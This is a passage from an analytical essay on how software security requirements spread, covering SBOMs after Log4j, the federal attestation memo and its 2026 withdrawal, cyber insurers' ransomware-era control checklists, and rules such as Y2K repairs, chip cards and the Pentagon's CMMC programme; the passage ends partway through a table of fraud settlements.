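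One analyst told Cybersecurity Dive that companies were "still trying to build their inventory before they start to react." The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reports that one federal department spent 33,000 hours responding. The board made Log4j its first case instead of SolarWinds, which the executive order had assigned it.

The board's findings on SBOMs did not fully support either side. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j. But when the board spoke to groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies. The board blamed inconsistent descriptions, a lack of automation and missing version numbers. Without version numbers, the search in the ClinicBook example would fail, because a list that gives only "log4j-core" doesn't show whether a copy is vulnerable.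 This evidence is about SBOMs at an early stage, though. Commerce had published its minimum elements only five months before the flaw became public, and few suppliers were shipping SBOMs that met them.

The board also found less damage than experts had predicted and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, although it admitted that many victims do not report attacks. Apache's developers told it that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw. Such testing would also have missed Heartbleed. The board thought a review by someone who understood the feature's risks could have found the Log4j flaw, but Log4j's volunteers had no money for one.

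The executive order came before Log4Shell, but Log4Shell might have turned the software bill of materials (SBOM) from a listed practice into a requirement. The Cyber Safety Review Board urged developers to ship SBOMs immediately and told the budget office and the officials who write federal contracting rules to set "clear and achievable expectations" for them.

### The attestation memo

Nine months after Log4Shell, budget office director Shalanda Young (2022) issued a memo, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain through Secure Software Development*, usually known by its number, M-22-18. It told agencies to use only software whose producers could attest that they followed NIST's secure-development practices. This applied to software developed or substantially updated after the memo's date, 14 September 2022. Under the memo, SBOMs "may be required by the agency", depending on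 how critical the software was, so there was still no government-wide duty to ask for them.

The attestation did cover static analysis. The order's fourth practice was to check for known and potential vulnerabilities with automated tools or "comparable processes", regularly and at least before each release. The standard form that suppliers signed included this commitment and others about build security and the origin of code. NIST's testing guidelines, which the order also commissioned, recommended static code scanning. An outside party was now asking ordinary software companies whether they scanned their code, eighteen years after Microsoft had begun requiring its own programmers to do so. The phrase "comparable processes" still allowed suppliers to avoid the tools, as Requirement 6.6 had allowed shops to do.

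Agencies did not have to check a supplier's signed attestation, so enforcement rested mainly on the signature and the threat of a fraud claim. An agency could ask for an outside assessment if the software was critical enough. A supplier that could not attest to every practice could list the gaps, describe what it did instead and promise a plan to fix them. If the agency found this satisfactory, it could keep using the product. A 2023 follow-up memo also required the agency to ask the budget office for an extension.

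The SolarWinds case shows that a company's statement about its own security may be worth little. Before the attack, SolarWinds had published a description of its security practices. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, sued the company for fraud, alleging among other things that this description was false. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

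The memo was slow to take effect. Young gave agencies 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and 365 days for the rest, but the government did not finish the form until March 2024, and the deadlines moved to June and September of that year. The order had also told officials to write the requirement into federal contracting rules and then remove products that failed it from government contracts, a much harsher sanction. They never completed that step. A contracting rule proposed in October 2023 would have made contractors keep SBOMs for software used in their work, but it was still a proposal in January 2026.

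In his last week in office, President Biden issued Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025), which stated that insecure software "remains a challenge" and added further duties, including attestations that a computer could check. President Trump removed these duties in June 2025. Carahsoft's *Executive Order 14028 Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, a summary by a company that sells software to the government, notes that the core of the 2021 order survived.

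### Medical devices, card payments and the EU

In a few markets an SBOM, or something close to it, is a legal or contractual condition of sale.

The strictest American rule covers medical devices. A law that Biden signed in December 2022 requires the maker of a new device that contains software and can connect to the internet to give the FDA an SBOM covering commercial and open-source components. The rule took effect on 29 March 2023, and from October 2023 the FDA could refuse to review an application without an SBOM, which keeps the device off the market. Devices already on the market are exempt unless the maker changes them enough to need a new application, so hospitals will have older machines without SBOMs for many years.

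The plans behind this law predate Log4Shell. The FDA announced in April 2018 that it wanted the power to require a bill of materials, and it put the idea into draft guidance that October. WannaCry, which had disrupted hospitals the year before, is a likely influence on those plans. Log4Shell probably helped the measure through Congress, which passed it a year after that vulnerability was disclosed.

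Card networks separately adopted a similar rule. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, published in March 2022, requires firms to keep an inventory of the third-party components in software written for them, so that they know what to patch. The rule became compulsory on 31 March 2025, through the same contracts that had earlier spread the use of antivirus software.

The European Union has the broadest law, the Cyber Resilience Act. It applies to most hardware and software products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own rules, and free software that nobody supplies commercially.

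| Date | What happened or happens |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2022 | The European Commission proposes the act |
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report flaws that attackers are using, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties apply, including the SBOM |

A maker that breaks the main security requirements faces fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The SBOM belongs in the product's technical file, where regulators can ask for it, but the maker need not publish it or give it to customers. It must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". Harbour could therefore comply by listing report-builder, and that list would not show the regulator or the hospital that ClinicBook contained Log4j. The reporting duty may do more good in the short run, because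 a company that has 24 hours to report an attack on its products will want to know what is in them.

The Commission's proposal cited WannaCry and a 2021 attack through Kaseya, a maker of network-management software, so SolarWinds was not its only basis. The American device law was likewise not based on Log4Shell.

### How many suppliers produce SBOMs, and how good they are

Survey figures for SBOM adoption are fairly high. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects and one of the three SBOM formats, surveyed 412 organisations in 2021 and found that 47 per cent produced or used SBOMs. Respondents were probably already interested in SBOMs, and an organisation that had made one SBOM counted the same as one that made them for every release. Public code suggests lower adoption. In 2023 Sabato Nocera and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for public projects that used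 SBOM tools and based their study on just 186 of them. Companies may produce SBOMs privately, so the rate for commercial software could be much higher than public code suggests.

Quality is the bigger problem. In 2023, researchers at Chainguard, which sells secure software components, tested about 3,000 SBOMs from open-source projects against the Commerce Department's minimum elements, and only about 1 per cent contained them all. Suppliers working to a contract may do better than projects that publish an SBOM as an experiment, but the minimum is not demanding.

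In 2024 Sheng Yu and colleagues ran four popular SBOM tools on 7,876 open-source projects and found that the tools gave inconsistent results and left out dependencies. Part of the reason is that several of them read the files in which programmers declare what their program needs, and those files do not always match the finished product. Commerce had advised making the list when the software is built for this reason. A hospital that gets a complete-looking SBOM from such a tool could still miss its copy of Log4j.

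### The withdrawal of January 2026

On 23 January 2026 the budget office withdrew M-22-18 and its follow-up. Suppliers of ordinary software had been subject to the attestation requirement for about sixteen months. Russell Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs.

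"Unproven" is partly fair. Nobody seems to have measured whether suppliers had fewer break-ins or flaws after signing the form, and the research on SBOMs is discouraging. But M-22-18 had never made SBOMs compulsory, so their faults are a weak reason for withdrawing the attestation. Sixteen months was also a short time to prove anything. The office could have added a duty to cover hardware without removing the one for software.

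The complaint about burden is harder to judge. M-22-18 had told agencies to encourage suppliers to write one attestation that every buyer could reuse. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, by lawyers who advise contractors, notes that suppliers can no longer rely on a single federal standard and will have to follow each agency's rules. A company that sells to ten agencies might have more paperwork than before, though it will have much less if most of them ask for nothing.

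Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software, and now of their hardware as well. They may continue to use the attestation form and may write contracts that entitle them to a current SBOM on request. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, says the 2021 order is still in force and advises companies not to treat the change "as a pass on software security". The US Army had already acted without waiting for the White House, telling its buyers in August 2024 to start requiring SBOMs in most new software contracts.

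Supporters of SBOMs could cite the government's own publications in response. SecurityWeek's *White House Scraps 'Burdensome' Software Security Rules* noted that the US and its allies had recently published guidance on the benefits of adopting SBOMs widely, which CISA and the NSA issued in September 2025 with partners in more than a dozen countries. Vought's memo itself refers agencies to CISA's draft update of the minimum elements, which would make the component hash a standard field. Supporters usually answer the objection that SBOMs are not good enough yet with Commerce's 2021 statement that "starting today is better than waiting for perfection." The Log4j board also argued that the government buys so much software that suppliers would improve their SBOMs if it insisted on them. The withdrawal removes some of that pressure.

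The withdrawal of M-22-18 followed a change of administration, not a security incident. A two-page memo was enough to withdraw it because M-22-18 was itself only a memo. A later budget director could restore the attestation requirement just as easily, but Congress would have to change the law to release device makers from their SBOM requirement.

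## Ransomware and the insurers' security checklist, 2013 to 2026

An application for cyber insurance is a lot like the attestation that federal software suppliers signed until January 2026, in that a manager answers questions about the company's security and signs the form. But an insurer pays for the losses if that security turns out to be poor, so it has a stronger reason than a government buyer to care about the answers. Insurers did little about this until ransomware cost them heavily in 2020 and 2021, after which they began turning away customers that lacked certain safeguards.

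### How an insurer can enforce a safeguard

A cyber policy typically pays for investigators, lawyers, income lost while computers are down and sometimes a ransom. This can weaken a customer's reasons to be careful. Suppose backups that attackers cannot reach would cost a company $30,000 a year and reduce its expected losses by $40,000. The company should buy them under Judge Hand's formula. But if a policy covers nearly all of those losses, most of the $40,000 saving goes to the insurer, and the company saves money by doing without the backups.

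An insurer can correct this by taking more than $30,000 off the premium of customers that have the backups. But it would need to know roughly what the backups are worth, which is difficult, so it is simpler to refuse to insure anyone without them. Insurers also use milder restrictions, such as a low cap on ransomware payments. Most policies last a year, so an insurer can raise its demands at each renewal.

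The checklist depends on truthful answers, and insurers mostly take the customer's word until there is a claim to investigate. An insurer that then finds a false answer has two main remedies. It can rely on an exclusion, a clause that lets it refuse a particular loss while the policy continues, or seek rescission, which cancels the policy as if it had never existed.

### Cottage Health

Cottage Health, a southern California hospital group, bought a policy with a $10 million limit from Columbia Casualty, part of the insurer CNA, starting on 1 October 2013. In its application, Cottage had said that it checked for patches weekly and installed them within 30 days, about what PCI DSS required of shops, and that it replaced the factory settings on its systems. According to a lawsuit by patients, the medical records of about 32,500 people became visible on the internet a week after the cover began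 and stayed visible until 2 December.

Columbia paid more than $5.1 million, most of it to settle the patients' lawsuit, but reserved the right to reclaim the money. Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement* (2016) alleges that a Cottage server still had a factory setting that let anybody log in anonymously, which allowed Google to list the records, and that some of Cottage's software was so old that patches no longer existed. The policy excluded any loss that involved a failure to "continuously implement the procedures and risk controls" described in the application. Columbia asked the court to apply the exclusion and to rescind the policy.

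Read literally, the clause was harsh, because a hospital that had promised to patch within 30 days could lose its cover over one late patch that played some part in a break-in. *New Case Highlights Deep Hole in Cyber Insurance Policies*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, calls such clauses "Mistake Exclusions" and says brokers should have had them removed. Customers buy cyber insurance largely because their staff make mistakes. The policy did protect Cottage if an employee had carelessly bypassed a safeguard, but Columbia argued there had been no safeguard to bypass.

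A judge dismissed Columbia's first suit in July 2015 because the policy required the two sides to try mediation before suing. A lawyer outside the case told Business Insurance (2015) that this was "not a ruling on the merits", so the exclusion remained untested. Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in May 2016. Meanwhile, California's attorney general was investigating the same breach. Advisen, which collects data on cyber losses, records that Cottage agreed in November 2017 to pay a $2 million penalty and improve its security. The settlement also covered a second exposure of records, in 2015.

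### The losses of 2019 to 2021

Early ransomware, such as CryptoLocker, which spread from September 2013, mostly demanded a few hundred dollars from whoever opened an infected attachment. By 2019 gangs were breaking into companies by hand, finding and deleting their backups, and demanding sums that sometimes reached millions of dollars. Late that year some gangs also began copying files before encrypting them and threatening to publish the copies, which gave even companies with good backups a reason to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated ransom payments at about $220 million in 2019 and more than $900 million in 2020.

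Insurers track the effect through the loss ratio, the share of premiums they spend on claims. The rest must cover staff, brokers' commissions and other costs, so a ratio in the high sixties leaves little or no profit.

| Year | US cyber loss ratio | Insurers or policies covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44.6% | 20 largest groups |
| 2020 | 66.9% | 20 largest groups |
| 2021 | 66% | Standalone cyber policies |
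| 2022 | 43% | Standalone cyber policies |
| 2024 | 48.7% | Whole industry |
| 2025 | 53% | Whole industry |

The rows come from different sources and do not cover quite the same business, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump in 2020 is clear. Carrier Management (2021) gives the figures for the largest groups, from a report by the state insurance regulators. It adds that at least one of those groups had a ratio of 114.1 per cent in 2020, meaning it spent more on claims than it collected.

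Cyber insurance prices soon rose. GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2021) cites a survey in which more than half of brokers' clients saw increases of 10 to 30 per cent in late 2020. Marsh, a large insurance broker, reported that by the last quarter of 2021 its American clients were paying 130 per cent more than a year before. *Best's Market Segment Report* (2022), from the insurance rating agency AM Best, found that total US cyber premiums rose 75 per cent in 2021. Some of that growth came from new customers, since GAO found that the share of one broker's clients buying cyber cover had grown from 26 per cent in 2016 to 47 per cent in 2020. Ransomware also hit CNA, Columbia Casualty's parent, in March 2021, and Bloomberg reported that the company paid $40 million.

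### The checklist

Insurers also became much more particular about who they would cover. Marsh drew up a list of twelve controls that they looked for and warned clients that without the first five they might not get an offer at all:

- **Multi-factor login.** Staff need a second proof of identity as well as a password, at least for remote access and administrators' accounts.
- **Endpoint detection.** Software on each machine watches how programs behave and can cut the machine off from the network.
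- **Backups.** The company keeps copies that an intruder cannot reach and tests that it can restore them.
- **Control of privileged accounts.** Few people hold administrators' powers, and the company records their use.
- **Email and web filtering.** Tools block malicious messages and sites.

Patching was also one of the twelve controls. *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest* (Hinton, 2026), a report for the trade site Cyber Insurance News, quotes Marsh as saying that some of the controls had become "a minimum requirement of insurers", so companies that wanted insurance had to adopt them.

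Two of the four practices traced here, patching and antivirus, reached insurers' forms in some version, with antivirus replaced by its successor, endpoint detection. Marsh's list does not include the other two, static analysis and SBOMs. Most insurance customers buy their software and cannot scan its source code. They could ask suppliers for SBOMs, but a list of software components would have done little against a gang that logged in with a stolen password.

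### International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020 after intruders obtained an administrator's username and password. Multi-factor login is designed to stop intruders who have only those credentials. When ICS applied to the insurer Travelers for a policy, it disclosed the attack and said it had improved its security. Its president also signed a statement about its use of multi-factor login. Travelers issued a $1 million policy that began on 4 April 2022, and ransomware hit ICS again in May.

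According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS had stated that staff and outsiders needed multi-factor login for email, remote access, and servers and other equipment inside the network. Travelers said that when it investigated the claim, it concluded that ICS used multi-factor login only on its firewall, not on the servers that the gang attacked. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) called the suit possibly one of the first of its kind.

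The case settled in less than two months. On 26 August 2022 the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the beginning, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The insurer paid ICS nothing for the attack, and each side paid its own lawyers. Because they settled, no judge decided whether the answers were false or how much a false answer must matter before an insurer can cancel a policy.

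Rescission is a much simpler threat than Columbia's exclusion because Travelers had to show only that it would not have sold the policy had it known the truth, not that a missing control had caused the loss. ICS may have misunderstood the form. A small manufacturer could believe that protecting the firewall protects everything behind it, and an insurer could not detect that mistake from yes-or-no answers.

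### A requirement without a triggering incident

Most of the pressure behind the insurers' checklist came from a large number of claims that the public never heard of, rather than from any single incident. Loss ratios jumped in 2020, and prices were already rising late that year, before the attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 stopped the flow of fuel to much of the US east coast. GAO's *Rising Cyberthreats Increase Cyber Insurance Premiums While Reducing Availability* connects the Colonial attack with insurers' efforts to limit their exposure, so the attack probably made them more cautious.

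Unlike Birkland's focusing event, this mechanism does not depend on public attention. An insurer adds up its claims every quarter whether or not the attacks make the news, and it can change its forms by the next renewal without a law or a committee.

The safeguards were not new. PCI DSS had required two-factor login for remote access to card systems since 2004, and companies had long kept backups. Endpoint detection was the newest of the main controls. A Gartner analyst named the category in 2013, but large companies had been buying it for several years before insurers asked for it.

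The checklist would have helped in many of the attacks. Colonial's chief executive told the Senate that the intruders used an old remote-access account that needed only a password. A second factor would probably have stopped them there. Good backups let a company restore its files without paying, but they don't protect it against a threat to publish stolen data.

The penalty works only on companies that want a policy. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) cites estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of small and midsize businesses buy cyber insurance and that such insurance covers about 1 per cent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. A company that finds the requirements too expensive can go without insurance, but a shop can hardly stop accepting cards.

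### Whether insurers improve security

Most of the academic research on this question covers the years before the ransomware losses, and it is fairly discouraging. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 200 policies and related documents that insurers had filed with state regulators, including the questions insurers asked applicants and the formulas they used to set premiums. A customer's size affected the price much more than its security did. Some insurers based their rates partly on what competitors charged.

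Shauhin Talesh (2018), a law professor, attended the insurance industry's conferences, read its materials and interviewed its staff. He argued that insurers had become "compliance managers" who gave customers training, legal advice and help after a breach. He was less hopeful in 2021, when he and Bryan Cunningham drew on sixty interviews and data from a company that scores firms' security, and judged the effect of insurers' new technical tools to be "largely symbolic".

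Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore (2020) reviewed the evidence for each way insurers might influence security. They found that insurers helped most clearly after an incident, by supplying lawyers and investigators who had handled many breaches. Before an incident, competition weakened insurers' influence, because an applicant who disliked a long questionnaire could go to an insurer with a short one. Wolff, who had earlier doubted that insurers could audit their customers, reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion in a 2022 history of the industry.

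The way companies respond to breaches makes it harder for insurers to learn from their claims. For a 2023 article, Daniel Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers often direct the investigation and discourage a written report, because customers suing over the breach might obtain it. The insurer then pays for the investigation without learning in any detail which safeguard failed.

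The hard years after 2020 are a partial answer to Woods and Moore. Nearly every insurer was losing money at once, so an applicant could no longer avoid the long questionnaire by going elsewhere. Requirements did rise, and ordinary companies installed multi-factor login because of them. It is harder to show that they had fewer break-ins as a result. Loss ratios fell by more than 20 points in 2022, and AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* on that year attributes the fall to higher prices, tighter underwriting and fewer ransomware attacks. Higher prices lower the ratio even if claims stay the same. Chainalysis also recorded a sharp fall in ransom payments in 2022, and the war in Ukraine, which disrupted several gangs, may explain part of it.

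### What the claims data show

Insurers and brokers can compare customers' checklist answers with their later claims, as Marsh did in a comparison published in 2023. Hardening, which means switching off features and connections that a system does not need, was associated with the largest reduction in incidents. Multi-factor login helped noticeably only in companies that used it everywhere that mattered. ICS, which had it only on its firewall, is an extreme example of partial use.

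Hinton (2026), in *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind*, describes a more recent comparison by Marsh, in which applicants with phishing-resistant multi-factor login had roughly twice the reduction in breach likelihood of those with other kinds. Phishing-resistant methods, such as hardware keys, work only on the genuine website, whereas an attacker can trick someone into typing a texted code into a fake login page.

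These figures are correlations and could be biased in several ways. A company that buys hardware keys for its staff probably also has a bigger security budget and better engineers, which could make the keys look more useful than they are. The customers also reported their own answers, which can be unreliable, as in the ICS case. Finally, the data leave out companies that insurers refused, which probably had the weakest security. This narrows the range of firms being compared and could make a control look less useful than it is.

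Coalition, an insurer, avoids the problem of self-reporting by scanning its customers' internet-facing systems from outside. In 2023 it reported that customers with at least one unfixed critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim. This does not prove that fixing the flaws would have prevented claims, because a company that leaves one flaw open tends to neglect other things. Coalition also sells a security product.

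### Falling prices

Higher prices attracted more insurers, and prices then began to fall. Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally* reports that US premiums fell 7 per cent in 2024, to $9.14 billion, while the number of claims rose almost 40 per cent. By the first quarter of 2026, prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row.

Insurers do not seem to have dropped the main items on their checklist. By August 2025, 90 to 100 per cent of applicants in almost every group Marsh looked at said they used multi-factor login. An insurer loses no customers by keeping a question that nearly everyone can answer yes to, but it also learns very little from the answers. Marsh concluded that having multi-factor login no longer separated good risks from bad ones.

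Insurers have been slower to add new demands. Hinton describes a manufacturer that required multi-factor login on every account but still lost £150,000 because it allowed text-message codes and an attacker captured one. Only 14 per cent of organisations use phishing-resistant multi-factor login, according to the login company Okta. In October 2026 a paper from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, proposed that insurers ask which type of multi-factor login an applicant uses and on which accounts. Yubico, which sells hardware login keys, worked on the paper, as did people from several large insurers.

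An insurer that made such keys compulsory in 2026 would risk losing customers to one that did not. Rising losses alone have not removed that risk. An AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News that the earlier ransomware surge "led to an immediate increase in pricing", whereas this time prices were falling faster as losses grew. One likely reason is that losses are still well below their 2020 level. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a scenario in which prolonged underpricing ends in a correction like the one in 2021, with sharp price rises and stricter standards. Insurers would probably make their next addition to the checklist during such a correction.

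### Patching conditions and the three-day clock

Columbia's 2013 form made a promise to patch within 30 days part of an all-or-nothing condition. In 2021 Chubb, one of the largest cyber insurers, offered a more gradual version, the Neglected Software Exploit Endorsement, which gives customers 45 days to patch a published flaw. According to *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* (Hinton, 2026), the customer then bears a growing share of any loss through that flaw, with steps at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days.

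Under those terms, a customer hit by WannaCry, 59 days after the patch was released, would have been on the first step. A Slammer victim, hit 185 days after the patch, would have been on the third. A sliding scale gives a late customer a reason to patch on day 100, unlike an exclusion that has already removed all cover.

The shortest patching deadline in CISA's BOD 26-04 is three days, compared with Chubb's 45. When CISA issued the directive in June 2026, Rosanes (2026) wrote in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* that it did not bind insurers but that they often treat government standards as a reference point. As of early November, no insurer appears to have made patching within three days a condition of cover, though insurers do not publish all their policy terms.

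Few customers could meet that limit. The median company that Moody's rates takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws in its systems that attackers are known to have exploited, a Moody's executive said after the PHP flaws became public. Many would miss even Chubb's limit. For now, insurers seem more likely to use patching speed to set prices. An analyst at CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, expects patching speed to become "a stronger underwriting signal" (Hinton, 2026, *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*).

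The PHP flaws may test this. Amazon saw attempts to exploit them four days before the patches came out, so even a three-day rule would have left systems exposed. Few claims had arrived by early November. Coalition's chief underwriting officer expected them to follow weeks after the break-ins, once the intruders had stolen data or demanded a ransom. If Chubb's 45 days began when PHP released its fixes on 21 October, they ended on 5 December.

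## Breaches that changed little, and rules that needed no disaster

Anyone who starts from a security rule and looks back for an incident that might have prompted it will usually find one, because computer incidents are frequent. This method misses large incidents that led to no rule, and it makes every rule look as if it needed an incident.

### The personnel office breach

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the US government's staff records, disclosed that intruders had stolen the records of 4.2 million current and former employees. A month later it announced a second theft, of background-check records for security clearances, that affected 21.5 million people. OPM's director resigned the next day. Officials suspected China.

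A 2004 presidential directive had already told agencies to issue smart cards for logging in to their computers, but OPM still let most users in with a password, and the intruders used a contractor's password. After the breach was disclosed in 2015, the White House gave civilian agencies 30 days to tighten their security, and the share of their users with strong login rose from 42 to 72 per cent in that time. Congress wrote the requirement into law that December. Yet in May 2021 the executive order that followed the SolarWinds attack gave agencies another 180 days to adopt multi-factor login and encryption.

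The breach therefore sped up an old requirement inside the government. It created no requirement for companies, many of which hold similar records, because no agency had the power to impose one on private employers in general.

### Change Healthcare and the stalled health rule

In February 2024, ransomware stopped Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. The chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth, told Congress that the intruders had used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor login, though company policy required it. Greig (2026) reports in *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill* that the attack exposed the information of 190 million people and disrupted the health system for months.

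The stricter health security rule that HHS proposed in January 2025 would have dealt with this. It would make multi-factor login and encryption compulsory, set a 15-day deadline for critical patches, and stop organisations from declining most "addressable" measures by giving a written reason.

HHS has since taken the final rule off its current agenda, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), a post by the EHR Association, the trade body for makers of health-record software. The association expects the rule no earlier than July 2027. It also objects that the draft calls for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

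The delay may be due as much to ordinary slowness as to opposition. In November 2026 HHS finished changing its separate rule on patients' privacy, 5 years and 11 months after proposing the change (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). At that pace, HHS would finish the security rule at the end of 2030.

Around the end of September 2026 the Senate passed, without a recorded objection, a bill that would make HHS require private healthcare organisations to adopt minimum safeguards such as multi-factor login. Greig describes it as a response to the Change Healthcare attack. The American Hospital Association supports the bill, partly because it includes grants, but wants to know whether it covers outside software and service companies, which account for many of the breaches. House leaders had not commented by 7 October. If the House doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January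 2027, the bill will lapse, as Representative Royce's bill on software inventories did.

Insurers had been demanding multi-factor login from hospitals since about 2021, so it was already common. Yet a company that handled a large part of the country's medical claims lacked it on one portal, and nearly three years later federal rules still do not require it by name.

Other responses came quickly but were later withdrawn. In 2024 investigators found a Chinese hacking group, Salt Typhoon, inside several large US telephone companies. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that an old wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks. It withdrew the ruling in November 2025, under new leadership. Two months later the budget office withdrew the software attestation requirement that had followed the SolarWinds breach.

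### The Year 2000 repairs

Many older programs stored a year as two digits. To work out the age of someone born in 1960, such a program would subtract 60 from 99 in 1999 and get 39. In 2000 it would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60. Programmers had known of the problem for decades. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on it.

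Regulators checked preparations for the Year 2000 computer bug before it had caused any serious failures. Bank examiners set deadlines for testing critical systems and could discipline banks that missed them. The Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to report their readiness, and in 1998 it brought cases against dozens of brokerage firms that had failed to file the required reports.

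The Year 2000 bug had a fixed date, which pushed companies to act much as a disaster normally does. A company could set a test computer's clock forward and watch its own programs fail. A company that neglected the repair would also bear most of the loss itself, so it had a reason to act that a shop with careless card security did not.

Little broke on 1 January 2000, though the US lost the use of some spy satellites for several days. Critics, including the economist John Quiggin, note that countries and small businesses that did little to prepare also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. They may have had few problems partly because they depended less on old custom-built programs and used commercial software that its makers had already repaired. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to know how large a disaster the Y2K repairs prevented. The rules were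 also temporary and left no lasting requirement.

### Chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless for the next one. Britain and much of Europe had moved to chips by the mid-2000s, while American shops kept using the stripe.

In August 2011 Visa announced that from 1 October 2015 it would change who paid for counterfeit fraud in American shops. Suppose a thief buys a $900 television with a counterfeit card made by copying the magnetic stripe of a chip card. Under the old rules, the bank that issued the genuine card normally bore the loss. Under the new rules, if the shop cannot read chips, the loss falls on the shop's bank, which passes it on to the shop. If the genuine card has no chip, the issuing bank still pays. The announcement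 gave shops and issuing banks a reason to buy equipment and four years to do it, but did not require them to.

The breach that people associate with American chip cards came 28 months after Visa announced its timetable for them in 2011. In November and December 2013, malicious software on the checkouts of the retailer Target copied the details of about 40 million cards. Target then brought forward its own $100 million chip programme, and in October 2014 President Obama ordered chips for government payment cards. Visa kept to its timetable. The breach probably made shops and banks take the timetable more seriously, but it cannot explain Visa's earlier decision, whose stated aims included preparing shops for payment by phone.

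Chips would not have kept the malware out of Target's checkouts, but they would have made the stolen data much less useful for making counterfeit cards, at least in shops that read chips. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at shops that had switched to chips. Thieves moved to online purchases, where the chip isn't used. Fuel stations had until 2017 to switch, but Visa postponed their deadline to April 2021 because pumps are expensive to replace.

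### Defence contractors

The Pentagon has spread security practices through its contracts, but slowly. In 2007 it began working with selected suppliers to protect sensitive data. In November 2013 it added a contract clause requiring suppliers to protect certain technical information and report break-ins. By 2016 the clause covered 110 safeguards from a NIST list, which contractors had until the end of 2017 to adopt. Foreign hackers had been copying weapons designs for years, but no single theft explains the clause.

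Contractors mostly vouched for themselves. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they did not apply the safeguards consistently, and GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) presents the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme as the response. An audit, in other words, did the work that people usually credit to a breach. CMMC has three levels:

- **Level 1.** A company that handles ordinary contract information checks itself every year against 15 basic safeguards.
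- **Level 2.** A company that handles more sensitive information must meet all 110. If the information is defence-related, an accredited outside assessor has to confirm this every three years.
- **Level 3.** A company that handles the most critical information must meet 24 more, and government assessors check.

The Pentagon issued a first rule in September 2020 and simplified the programme in November 2021 after small companies complained about cost and complexity. It completed the programme rule in October 2024. Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts on 10 November 2025, twelve years after the original clause. Compulsory outside assessments were due on 10 November 2026.

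On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, suspended the Phase II requirements of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that the suspension also covers the later phases but leaves the 110 safeguards and the self-assessments in force. According to Lopez's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs". She also said there were too few assessors to meet the November date. GAO had warned four months earlier that the Pentagon had no documented plan for such a shortage.

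In 2021 the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration's estimate reaches about $593,800 for a small firm, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The two agencies were probably counting different things. A firm that had never put the 110 safeguards in place would have to pay for them as well as for the assessor, though it had already promised them in its contract.

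*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes Davies as saying that more than half of over 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments favoured the pause. This is unsurprising, since the contractors who responded would have paid for the assessments. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, replied that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It also has an obvious interest, but recent fraud cases support its argument.

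Those cases use the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly bills the government on false terms can owe up to three times the loss, plus penalties. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

| Announced | Contractor | Payment | Alleged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Reported a high score and left it uncorrected after a consultant found a very low one |
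| May 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Lacked required safeguards on a system used for defence work |
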